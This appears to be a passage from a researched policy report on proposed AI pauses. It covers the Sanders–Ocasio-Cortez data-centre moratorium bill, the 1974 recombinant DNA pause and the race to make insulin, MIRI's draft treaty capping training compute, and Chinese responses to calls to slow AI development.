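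Milder rules can also favour big firms. Newsweek reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed that data centres supply their own power, so that households do not pay for it. That may be fair to households, but Microsoft can finance a power station much more easily than a new cloud company can.

Sanders' bill would protect Big Tech, though that does not appear to be his aim. Announcing it, he said that the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide its future, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. His statement addresses who should make the decisions, but not who would own the machines while Congress made them.

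The sponsors could better answer that the largest owners' share of the world's AI compute was already growing, so a freeze might leave them with a smaller share than they would otherwise have had. Mittal compares a freeze with an open market in which newcomers are catching up, but for chips, at least, no such market existed in 2025.

### Would the industry move abroad?

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that if only the United States pauses, computing power, capital and talent will eventually regroup elsewhere, outside the reach of democratic governments. One country that refuses to join is enough for this to happen, since it can become a haven for everyone else's data centres. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* similarly accuses Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of letting other countries surpass America's leading companies.

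Johor suggests that Leicht is right about the direction. Local bans in the United States are a weaker test. Tom's Hardware reported in October that more than 300 of them were holding up only 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts due in 2027. A builder blocked in one county can often try the next.

Leaving the United States would be much harder, because the sponsors rely on the export ban to deter relocation. Under the bill, a company could move its money to Malaysia but could not ship American chips there for a new AI data centre. China could continue with its own chips, but Chinese companies would start with about 5% of the world's AI compute, against 71% for the five largest American owners. Even if the Chinese companies doubled their stock every year while the Americans added nothing, they would need almost four years to catch up. For most of that time, a researcher who wanted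 the most computing power would have little reason to leave California.

Leicht replies that export controls cannot stop supply chains from migrating over time, or existing chips abroad from ending up in fewer hands. The bill partly addresses the second problem by restricting re-exports and transfers of hardware within a country. But it restricts only hardware, so an American laboratory could still rent time in an existing foreign data centre. The laboratories with the most money would outbid local users for that time, which would favour leading developers over trailing ones. Leicht is probably right about supply chains, because most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the ban works only as long as foreign manufacturers respect it.

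Relocation is therefore a weak objection to a freeze of a year or two, but a serious one to a freeze of ten years. The Sanders bill could lead to either, because the length of its freeze depends on when Congress agrees about jobs, wealth, product safety and the climate, and Congress is usually slow to agree on these issues.

Leicht also doubts that the bill would pass intact. A coalition worried about electricity bills and jobs would care less about the details of export law, so "you'll get a pause, but perhaps not the export ban". A pause without the ban would be much worse for the United States. Nvidia would lose sales to new American data centres and have a strong incentive to sell those chips abroad, probably at lower prices, which would give foreign developers more computing power.

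Many supporters of a pause accept that the United States should not stop alone, so they propose a treaty. Sanders has moved towards this position. In April he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss how their countries could cooperate, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). In May, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Mittal objects that arms treaties count physical objects in known places, while anyone can copy software. This is a good objection to a ban on models, but it applies less to data centres, which are large physical objects in known places.

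Leicht thinks that politicians will pass the domestic law first because it is easier, and that the United States has too little influence over its allies and too little leverage over China to obtain a treaty quickly. The bill is open to this criticism. Its findings include statements by Amodei and Hassabis in favour of slowing down or pausing if other countries do the same, yet the moratorium would begin on the day of enactment, whether or not any other country had agreed to anything. The sponsors could delay the start until China and other countries with large data centres had passed similar laws. That would meet the two men's condition, but it would also allow any one of those countries to postpone the moratorium indefinitely.

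## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists paused some of their research in 1974, and historians have followed what happened to the people involved. That July, a group of American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They then put the joined DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which copy it as they multiply. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying a gene from a cancer virus, for example, could escape and spread.

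### The laboratory that had already stopped alone

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led the 1974 appeal. His laboratory had paused some of its work more than two years earlier, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, had planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. She dropped the plan after another biologist objected in the summer of 1971, and Berg suspended that line of work the following winter. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA. Mertz used it to combine virus and bacterial DNA, but destroyed the result without putting it into bacteria.

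Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then used the new method on non-viral DNA. By March 1973 bacteria were copying the DNA they had joined. That autumn Cohen and Boyer succeeded with frog DNA, working with another of Berg's students, and Berg heard about it only afterwards. Stanford later applied for a patent naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors.

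In less than two years, Berg's group lost its lead to people using methods it had published. Anthropic predicted the same outcome for an AI laboratory that pauses alone. But Berg gained influence over the rules, because the National Academy of Sciences put him in charge of the committee that wrote the 1974 appeal.

### From a halt to graded rules

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings called plasmids that carry genes into bacteria. For other animal DNA, the 11 signatories asked only for caution. They also asked for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes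 of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

The pause was narrow, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. Few laboratories could do the work, and no company was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA, so stopping meant giving up far less than it would for an AI company today.

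The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The 150 participants agreed that most work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that some experiments should still wait. The original halt had lasted seven months. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) describes a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which overstates the halt's length and breadth.

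Research not covered by the halt continued. Stern notes that methods for reading DNA and for building it from chemicals improved considerably. Walter Gilbert of Harvard University shared a Nobel Prize for a reading method, and the building methods would soon matter to Boyer.

The pause did not cover patents. Stanford filed its application in November 1974, during the pause, because a legal deadline was approaching. The inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the appeal for the pause. Yi reports that Stanford officials worried about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". The patent office accepted most of the claims on the process in March 1975.

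On 23 June 1976, NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter guidelines (NIH 1976). They set four levels of containment, from P1, which required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required a laboratory similar to those used for military germ-warfare research. The guidelines covered NIH's own laboratories and those it funded. Other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but no law imposed the guidelines, and companies spending their own money were not formally bound.

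### Three teams and one hormone

People with diabetes were injecting insulin from cattle and pigs. Three teams set out to make human insulin instead, using bacteria that carried the human gene. Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. The third was Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in April 1976.

The university teams worked from natural genes. They extracted messenger RNA, a cell's working copy of a gene, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. Genentech instead paid Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, specialists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build the gene from chemicals.

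UCSF was ahead at first. Early in 1977 its researchers put the rat insulin gene into bacteria, but they used a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but not yet certified. Stern writes that the work stopped when Rutter learned of the breach, whereas Yi dates the breach's discovery to 4 February and says the researchers studied the bacteria until 3 March. The team eventually destroyed the bacteria and published a version of the experiment that used a certified plasmid. Some people later doubted the published account because the team had finished only three weeks after the certification.

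Walter Gilbert's group had bacteria making rat insulin by mid-1978. A university could meet the strict precautions required for rat genes, but human genes required P4, the highest containment level, and hardly any civilian laboratory qualified. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert remembers flying over with a laboratory in a kit, showering on the way in and out, and keeping gas masks within reach.

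The attempt failed. According to Stern, the group had contaminated its material while preparing for the trip, discovered this only after a good deal of work in England, and had no time to start again. Yi writes that the team was limited to rat genes in Britain, but Gilbert says the aim was human insulin, which would explain the need for a P4 laboratory. The drug company Eli Lilly sent Axel Ullrich of the UCSF team to its facility in France, where the rules were slightly looser, but his material became contaminated on the way.

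Genentech's team made human insulin in bacteria on 24 August 1978, after doing much of its work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. The company announced the result on 6 September 1978, according to *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*. Yi incorrectly dates the announcement to 1979.

### Why Genentech did not need a P4 laboratory

Genentech was a private company and used synthetic DNA. Either fact could have exempted it from the strictest rules, but the synthetic DNA probably mattered more.

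Being private helped Genentech less than one might expect, because it relied on other people's laboratories. In 1977, as a trial run for insulin, it used bacteria to make somatostatin, a simpler human hormone. Boyer's laboratory at UCSF did the splicing, and UCSF had to follow the guidelines, as the trouble over the rat gene had shown. Eli Lilly was also private, but Ullrich still could not work with human genes in California using its money.

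Stern's claim that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic material may be too strong. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reproduces the guidelines, which define recombinant DNA as segments joined outside a cell that can then copy themselves inside one. The definition does not exempt synthetic segments, and an artificial insulin gene spliced into a plasmid seems to fit it. Genentech's work more likely fell under the guidelines but needed only light precautions, because the strict levels were meant for natural DNA that might contain an unnoticed virus, and Genentech's chemists knew exactly what their DNA contained.

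### How much the rules explain

Yi argues that the contest might have ended differently without Asilomar. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and Riggs later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The rules also sent Gilbert's group to England, where it had only one month, whereas at Harvard it could have prepared fresh material and tried again. *The New Insulin*, in Invention & Technology, also describes legal restrictions as hampering Harvard more than Genentech.

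But the scientists' own aims strongly influenced whether they used synthetic DNA or natural genes. Riggs and Itakura had applied to NIH for a grant to make somatostatin from synthetic DNA while they were still negotiating with Genentech, so they wanted to do this work anyway. NIH turned them down. The university teams preferred natural genes because they could learn from them how cells control insulin production. Rutter told Stern that synthesis was "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge".

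The universities could answer most of their questions with rat genes, and according to Stern they turned seriously to human insulin only in the summer of 1978, when Genentech had nearly finished. Harvard had also spent much of 1977 on a cloning method that did not work. The P4 rule may have encouraged both universities to keep using rat genes longer, though Stern's interviews with the scientists suggest they had little scientific reason to switch sooner.

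Genentech had also planned for manufacturing. Its team knew how to separate the insulin from the bacterial protein attached to it, whereas Gilbert's group had no reliable way to harvest its product. Stern thinks that if the Porton Down experiment had worked, Harvard might have roughly tied with Genentech in the laboratory but would still have been much further from a medicine. The rules probably made Genentech the clear winner of a scientific race that would otherwise have been close, but the company would have had the commercial advantage anyway.

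### Who came out ahead

Genentech gained most visibly. It began with about $100,000 from investors and no laboratory of its own, yet beat two of the strongest groups in the field. It later hired Ullrich and another researcher from Goodman's laboratory.

The established laboratories had mixed results. Stanford and UCSF had an early patent claim, and Gilbert's group produced influential science. The laboratories also had influence over the guidelines. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 appeal, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft, and at a public hearing the biologist Roy Curtiss warned that scientists with a stake in the research might look self-interested. But if this was regulatory capture, it was not very successful, because NIH adopted stricter rules than the Asilomar meeting had wanted, and those rules heavily burdened leading university laboratories.

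Some specialists felt that others had written rules at their expense. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who helped prepare for Asilomar, complained that people working with microorganisms faced the harshest prohibitions. He thought virologists had too much influence over the discussions.

Eli Lilly did well without winning the scientific contest. It was already the main American producer of insulin, and it signed contracts with competing groups, according to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*. After Genentech succeeded, Lilly made a deal with it, built the factories and took the product through regulatory approval. By 1995, Stern reports, Lilly's bacterial insulin accounted for more than 60% of American insulin sales. A new company had overtaken the universities, but the biggest seller kept its position because it could pay whoever won. Google or Microsoft could similarly keep its position after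 an AI pause by paying whichever developer succeeds.

### The committee that outlasted its purpose

NIH gained too. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which it set up in October 1974 as Berg's group had asked, first met just after Asilomar. Under the 1976 guidelines the committee could revise the rules, certify the combinations of bacteria and plasmids that riskier experiments required, and approve large-scale work with DNA known to make harmful products. NIH staff could not award a grant for recombinant DNA research that did not conform. A funding agency had become a gatekeeper, and a delay in its paperwork could hold up a leading laboratory, as UCSF found in 1977. (The auditors and agencies that would supervise an AI pause could acquire similar power.)

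NIH began to relax its rules on DNA from higher organisms in late 1978, within months of Genentech's success. Yi connects this to the discovery that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, which made an inserted gene less likely to do anything dangerous. The strictest rules had lasted about two and a half years, almost exactly the period of the insulin contest. Gilbert's group would presumably have had an easier time starting a year later, but by then Genentech had its contract with Lilly.

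By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the committee had less to do. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the committee agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond to a report suggesting that the committee also review proposals to transfer DNA into people. By January 1984 a working group had proposed a plan for these reviews.

The committee continued for decades because of its new task. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records a July 1996 proposal to abolish it, but the committee survived. It stopped reviewing individual gene-transfer studies only in April 2019, when NIH decided that the reviews duplicated the work of other regulators. NIH then renamed it and gave it a broader role in emerging biotechnology, according to MABION (2019). By then, the committee had kept its old name and some form of oversight for more than 44 years,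 while the research halt had lasted seven months.

The committee still had a use later in its life, because gene therapy brought its own dangers and it made sense to have an experienced committee review them. But its history suggests that a regulator created for a temporary AI pause is likely to take on new work and outlast the pause.

### Where the line fell

The lead in 1976 was a poor predictor of who won in 1978. Harvard and UCSF had the experience, but their method used natural human genes, which required P4 containment, while synthetic genes did not. The restriction also made gene synthesis more valuable. Itakura cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks, and a company that could avoid P4 by using his method had good reason to pay for it.

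An AI pause that banned training runs above a set number of operations would create a similar incentive to get more out of smaller runs. Chinese developers might be well placed to do this, since Moonshot roughly matched Grok 4 with a far smaller run. A trailing developer below the threshold could therefore overtake a leader that had built its methods around very large runs, unless the leader's researchers found the same savings first.

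By using synthetic insulin DNA, Genentech avoided the rules and also much of the danger they addressed, since synthetic insulin DNA could not contain a hidden virus. A small training run that produces a dangerous AI model would stay under a pause's threshold without avoiding the danger. If regulators responded by lowering the threshold, the pause would restrict developers it had previously exempted, some of whom might have joined because of that exemption.

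## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence and the American lead

On 22 October 2025, a group that included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which was also behind the 2023 letter, organised the call. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement has 71,390 signatures.

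The statement contains nothing about who would keep existing models and chips, who would police the ban, or what countries behind the frontier would get for joining. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others complained that it lacked detail on how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details. Leaving them out probably also helped attract signatories who agree on little else.

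Within a month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty of 15 articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their 2026 conference version presents the draft as an example of what the prohibition in the October statement could look like in practice.

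### What the draft forbids

Article I bans superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce such a system, so the treaty's practical limits apply to things inspectors can count.

Developers could train models freely with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, with possible exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Existing models could stay in use, but further training would be capped at 10²³ operations per model.

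These limits are very low. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum compute, and even Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model trained with relatively little, took about six times. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the limits by citing uncertainty about how much training is dangerous.

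Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, a developer could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within the limit after about 20 months. A later analysis on MIRI's blog suggests that the requirement might fall 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up. They could then train such a model within the limit after about five months.

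The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, more efficient chips, and better chip manufacturing. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

### Chips, inspectors and the council

Within 120 days, member countries would have to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size would be little help in breaking the training ban.

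Under the draft treaty, owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored through inspectors, cameras and checks on power use and network traffic. Small clusters would move into bigger sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Chip factories could keep producing if inspectors could track their output.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states might join, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council's membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries.

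The consensus rule also applies to short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Under the current draft, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, but a smaller country could not. The two governments would still watch each other with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

### Staying out, leaving and ending the halt

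Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Those countries could still rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest members could end this access too. Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes against them.

These measures are meant to keep outsiders from overtaking the members. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could prevent this without every country joining. That is plausible for a country that imports all its chips, but less so for a nuclear power with chips of its own, because members would be very unlikely to bomb it over a data centre.

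A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them out of the country. Under these terms, the United States would have to give up the most to leave, but in practice it would be very hard to make either council member surrender its chips.

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. In the accompanying explanation, but not in the articles themselves, they suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Changing the agreement's basic terms requires consensus on the council, so either Washington or Beijing could keep the halt in place after the other wanted to end it.

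Another suggested condition is a globally monitored project to develop AI. If that project replaced the race between private companies, American companies would not resume where they had left off, even after the halt ended.

### Authoritarian risk and cost

Scher and colleagues list the draft's disadvantages, including that governments could abuse the powers it gives them. The treaty would gather chips into monitored sites, and it might have officials interview researchers, track their employment and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations.

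The paper replies that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse, the paper proposes narrow powers, transparency and shared international control, and the draft treaty requires members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The comparison is a little awkward for them, because they do not expect anyone to build an obedient superintelligence soon. It should be more persuasive to readers who are more optimistic about the technology. The draft itself would still be dangerous, because it would give two governments, one of them authoritarian, a veto over how everyone else trains AI.

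Scher and colleagues argue that cheaper plans would fail because better methods would still make AI dangerous if only chips were limited, and a five-year pause might be too short. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts "a real impact to economic growth" but expects the halt to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP.

How persuasive this is depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is. A 10% chance, the figure Scher and colleagues use for argument's sake, would justify nearly any of these burdens if the agreement removed most of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would see the same draft as imposing huge burdens for very little protection.

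### Why the American lead would stop counting

The draft also "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", as Scher and colleagues put it, mostly because developers with far fewer chips could also reach its limit on training runs. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could complete the largest permitted run in about 12 days, while training a model the size of Grok 4 on the same chips would take about 16 years. Those chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and universities could afford. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish the permitted run in under three hours, but it could not legally train anything bigger.

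American companies would therefore no longer gain an advantage in training general-purpose models from owning far more chips than anyone else. They could not build a larger model, and the research limits would stop them from building a much better small one. The United States would also lose its best chance of reaching superintelligence first. MIRI sees losing that chance as a benefit because it expects superintelligence to destroy whoever builds it, but someone who thinks an American company could build it safely would see this loss as the draft's biggest drawback.

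But "cedes" is too strong for the models people already use. China could not legally train a new model to match the best American ones, because the same limit would apply to China. The present gap would remain, except for what followers gained through limited further training and better prompting. American companies would also have far more chips to run their models on for customers.

The paper defends a limit below the current frontier by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships. That treaty made the leading navies scrap dozens of ships, whereas the AI draft lets leading companies keep every model they have, including unreleased ones. The draft would also reward whoever finished a large training run the day before it took effect, and the companies with the most chips would be best placed to do that.

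This exemption looks more valuable now than when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. They judged that the AI systems of August 2025 could not obviously speed up AI research much, and warned that systems that could would require controls on running models as well as training them. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. An updated draft would probably have to restrict how companies use their best existing models, and that would reduce the American lead much more than the training limit does.

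### Where it is a ceiling and where it is a standstill

The draft treaty would cap new models far below the frontier. A country with no strong models could train one with up to 10²⁴ operations if American and Chinese inspectors approved, but it could not match what the leaders already have. The draft would freeze the best existing models at their current level.

The draft treaty would also nearly halt research. Companies would keep the methods they already know, but the draft forbids anyone to publish or teach banned research. A leading laboratory that helped a poorer country catch up might therefore violate the treaty.

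Chips are harder to classify. Owners keep the chips they have, and members can buy more from one another, unless the council caps production. An AI chip usually lasts only a few years, so all of today's chips would need replacing during a halt of several decades. The American share would then depend on who bought the replacements, and American companies might buy fewer without frontier training.

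The treaty's rules on chipmaking come closest to a freeze on new entrants. Existing factories can keep operating, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within one country, needs the council's unanimous approval.

### What three kinds of state would keep

The table shows how the draft would affect the two leading countries and a member with little AI industry. The figures for models and chips are the estimates used earlier for the end of 2025 and for 2026.

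| | United States | China | Member with little AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Keeps the best ones | Keeps models roughly three to eight months behind | Keeps what it has, including downloaded open-weight models |
| Chips | Five companies keep 71% of the world's AI compute | Companies keep about 5% | Keeps any it owns and can buy more |
| Chip factories | Keeps them, but needs China's consent for new equipment | Keeps them, but needs American consent for new equipment | Needs consent from both to equip one |
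| Gives up | Larger models, better chips and the chance to reach superintelligence first | The chance to overtake the United States | The option of building a frontier industry |
| Influence over the rules | Veto | Veto | Advice, but no veto |

The United States has the most to lose. Nvidia could keep selling its current designs but could not freely develop better ones. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. In return, Washington would get inspectors in China and an assurance that its closest rival had stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

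China would gain most in status, because it would have the same formal power as the United States. It might also gain hardware, because the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. The United States could still keep its own export controls, but the case for them would be weaker because inspectors would be checking what Chinese companies did with the chips.

The drawback for China is in manufacturing, where the draft restricts "advancements in the fabrication" of AI chips. It doesn't specify whether a Chinese factory makes an advance when it learns to do what a Taiwanese one already does. If that counts, China's disadvantage in chipmaking could last as long as the agreement. An American veto on equipment would have much the same effect. China's government would have to weigh this against its stated aims for AI, which do not include a halt.

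A country with little AI industry would give up the chance to build superintelligence, which it was unlikely to do soon. It could still run existing models, work on uses such as medical diagnosis, and train small systems without approval. It would not have to contribute to the agreement's regular budget, which the council members would fund. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the draft, calls access to permitted AI infrastructure a "natural incentive" to join.

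That incentive is rather weak. Many countries can already buy chips and rent models, so the offer is largely a promise not to take that access away. The articles provide no money for poorer members, no transfer of technology and no right to use another member's models. A separate appendix describes pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without running their own programmes, but Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

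Ordinary members would also have little say. Each could send a representative to the division that classifies research, ask for inspections, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But an amendment would take effect once the council agreed, even if other members objected. For example, if the United States and China lowered the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to eight, a university in Kenya or Chile would have to comply.

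A proposal that eva b posted on the forum LessWrong aims to give such countries more leverage. Middle powers would form their own coalition and adopt a system of checks like the one in MIRI's draft. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition, including superpowers, and restrict imports of AI services from them. The threat would be most effective if the coalition included the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country with neither such a company nor a large market would still have little to bargain with.

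## What China and other states behind the frontier say

The draft treaty would give China a veto, but China did not write it. Since 2023, Chinese officials have mainly asked that no country be able to stop another from developing AI. They have also promised to keep AI under human control. A pause could be consistent with both positions or only the second, depending on its design.

### Equal rights to develop AI

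China set out its position in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), seven months after the 2023 pause letter. The initiative calls for every country to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. "Coercive measures" clearly refers to American limits on chip exports, which Washington had tightened that same week.

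China supports testing AI according to its level of risk and wants developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control. It also backs discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. The initiative contains no proposal to halt or slow AI development.

A standstill would be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI, because the leader would keep systems that nobody else could build. A ceiling would be easier to accept, since every country could reach the same level. But if the ceiling were below models that American companies already had and could keep using, as in the draft treaty, China could object for the same reason.

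In July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries. Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post that more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored the resolution, which affirmed equal opportunities in non-military AI so that developing countries would "not be further left behind".

The United States could easily support the resolution because it is non-binding. The *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* also refers to transferring technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can refuse to share its technology. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help but attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

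### China's own organisation

In July 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them. Two weeks later, Vietnam, Iran, Togo, Sudan and Brunei also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

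WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services. According to RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions would slow AI development.

At the conference where China launched the organisation, Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). If 100 countries took part, each would get an average of ten places a year. Xi also promised regional centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. This help is useful, but it includes no chips and would not bring any country near the frontier. Chinese open-weight models probably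 do more for access to AI than all these promises.

China gains influence in return. If dozens of countries adopt technical standards written in Shanghai, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. China would also enter any negotiation over a pause with a group of governments already used to working with it. China still describes the UN as the main channel for AI governance, although it has built this organisation outside the UN system.

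UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The draft treaty, which Washington and Beijing would run, would conflict with that principle and with China's own call in 2023 for equal rules for all countries.

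### China's answer to the calls to slow down

The Chinese government had to respond more directly after 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" and the heads of rival companies agreed. Its first response, on 14 September, was hostile. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

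Guo was milder the next day. Asked again about the American calls, he said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before, and said no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own. He did not say whether China would ever agree to slow down.

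Chinese officials worry about AI too, though partly about different things from Amodei. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. A pause on frontier training would do little to reduce that risk, because existing models can already write as much political material as anyone wants.

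People outside the government rejected a pause more bluntly. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, who runs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted rules that make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

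*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, treats Amodei's proposal as a way to protect the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

Ma was wrong about the companies, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and did so again four days after the article appeared. But the suspicion about American motives has a basis, because Amodei wrote that coordination could protect the US lead, and his essay came with requests for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation. A Chinese official could accept all of the essay's safety arguments and still object to that combination.

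Senator Sanders had urged Donald Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause at their meeting in Washington in late September. They instead agreed to much smaller steps, setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and holding a dialogue on AI in November, according to the Associated Press (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, went a little further. He said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and that their relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). No senior Chinese official came closer to accepting a joint slowdown. If Xie meant both phrases, the only kind of pause that fits them is a ceiling, which restrains the leader while letting the follower catch up, but no Chinese official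 has proposed one.

China could still carry out its stated plans for AI fairly well under a ceiling. Its main domestic programme, called AI Plus, is about using AI in factories, services and public administration, which existing models can do. China would lose the chance to overtake the United States, and perhaps some trust from its own companies, which would have to admit inspectors.

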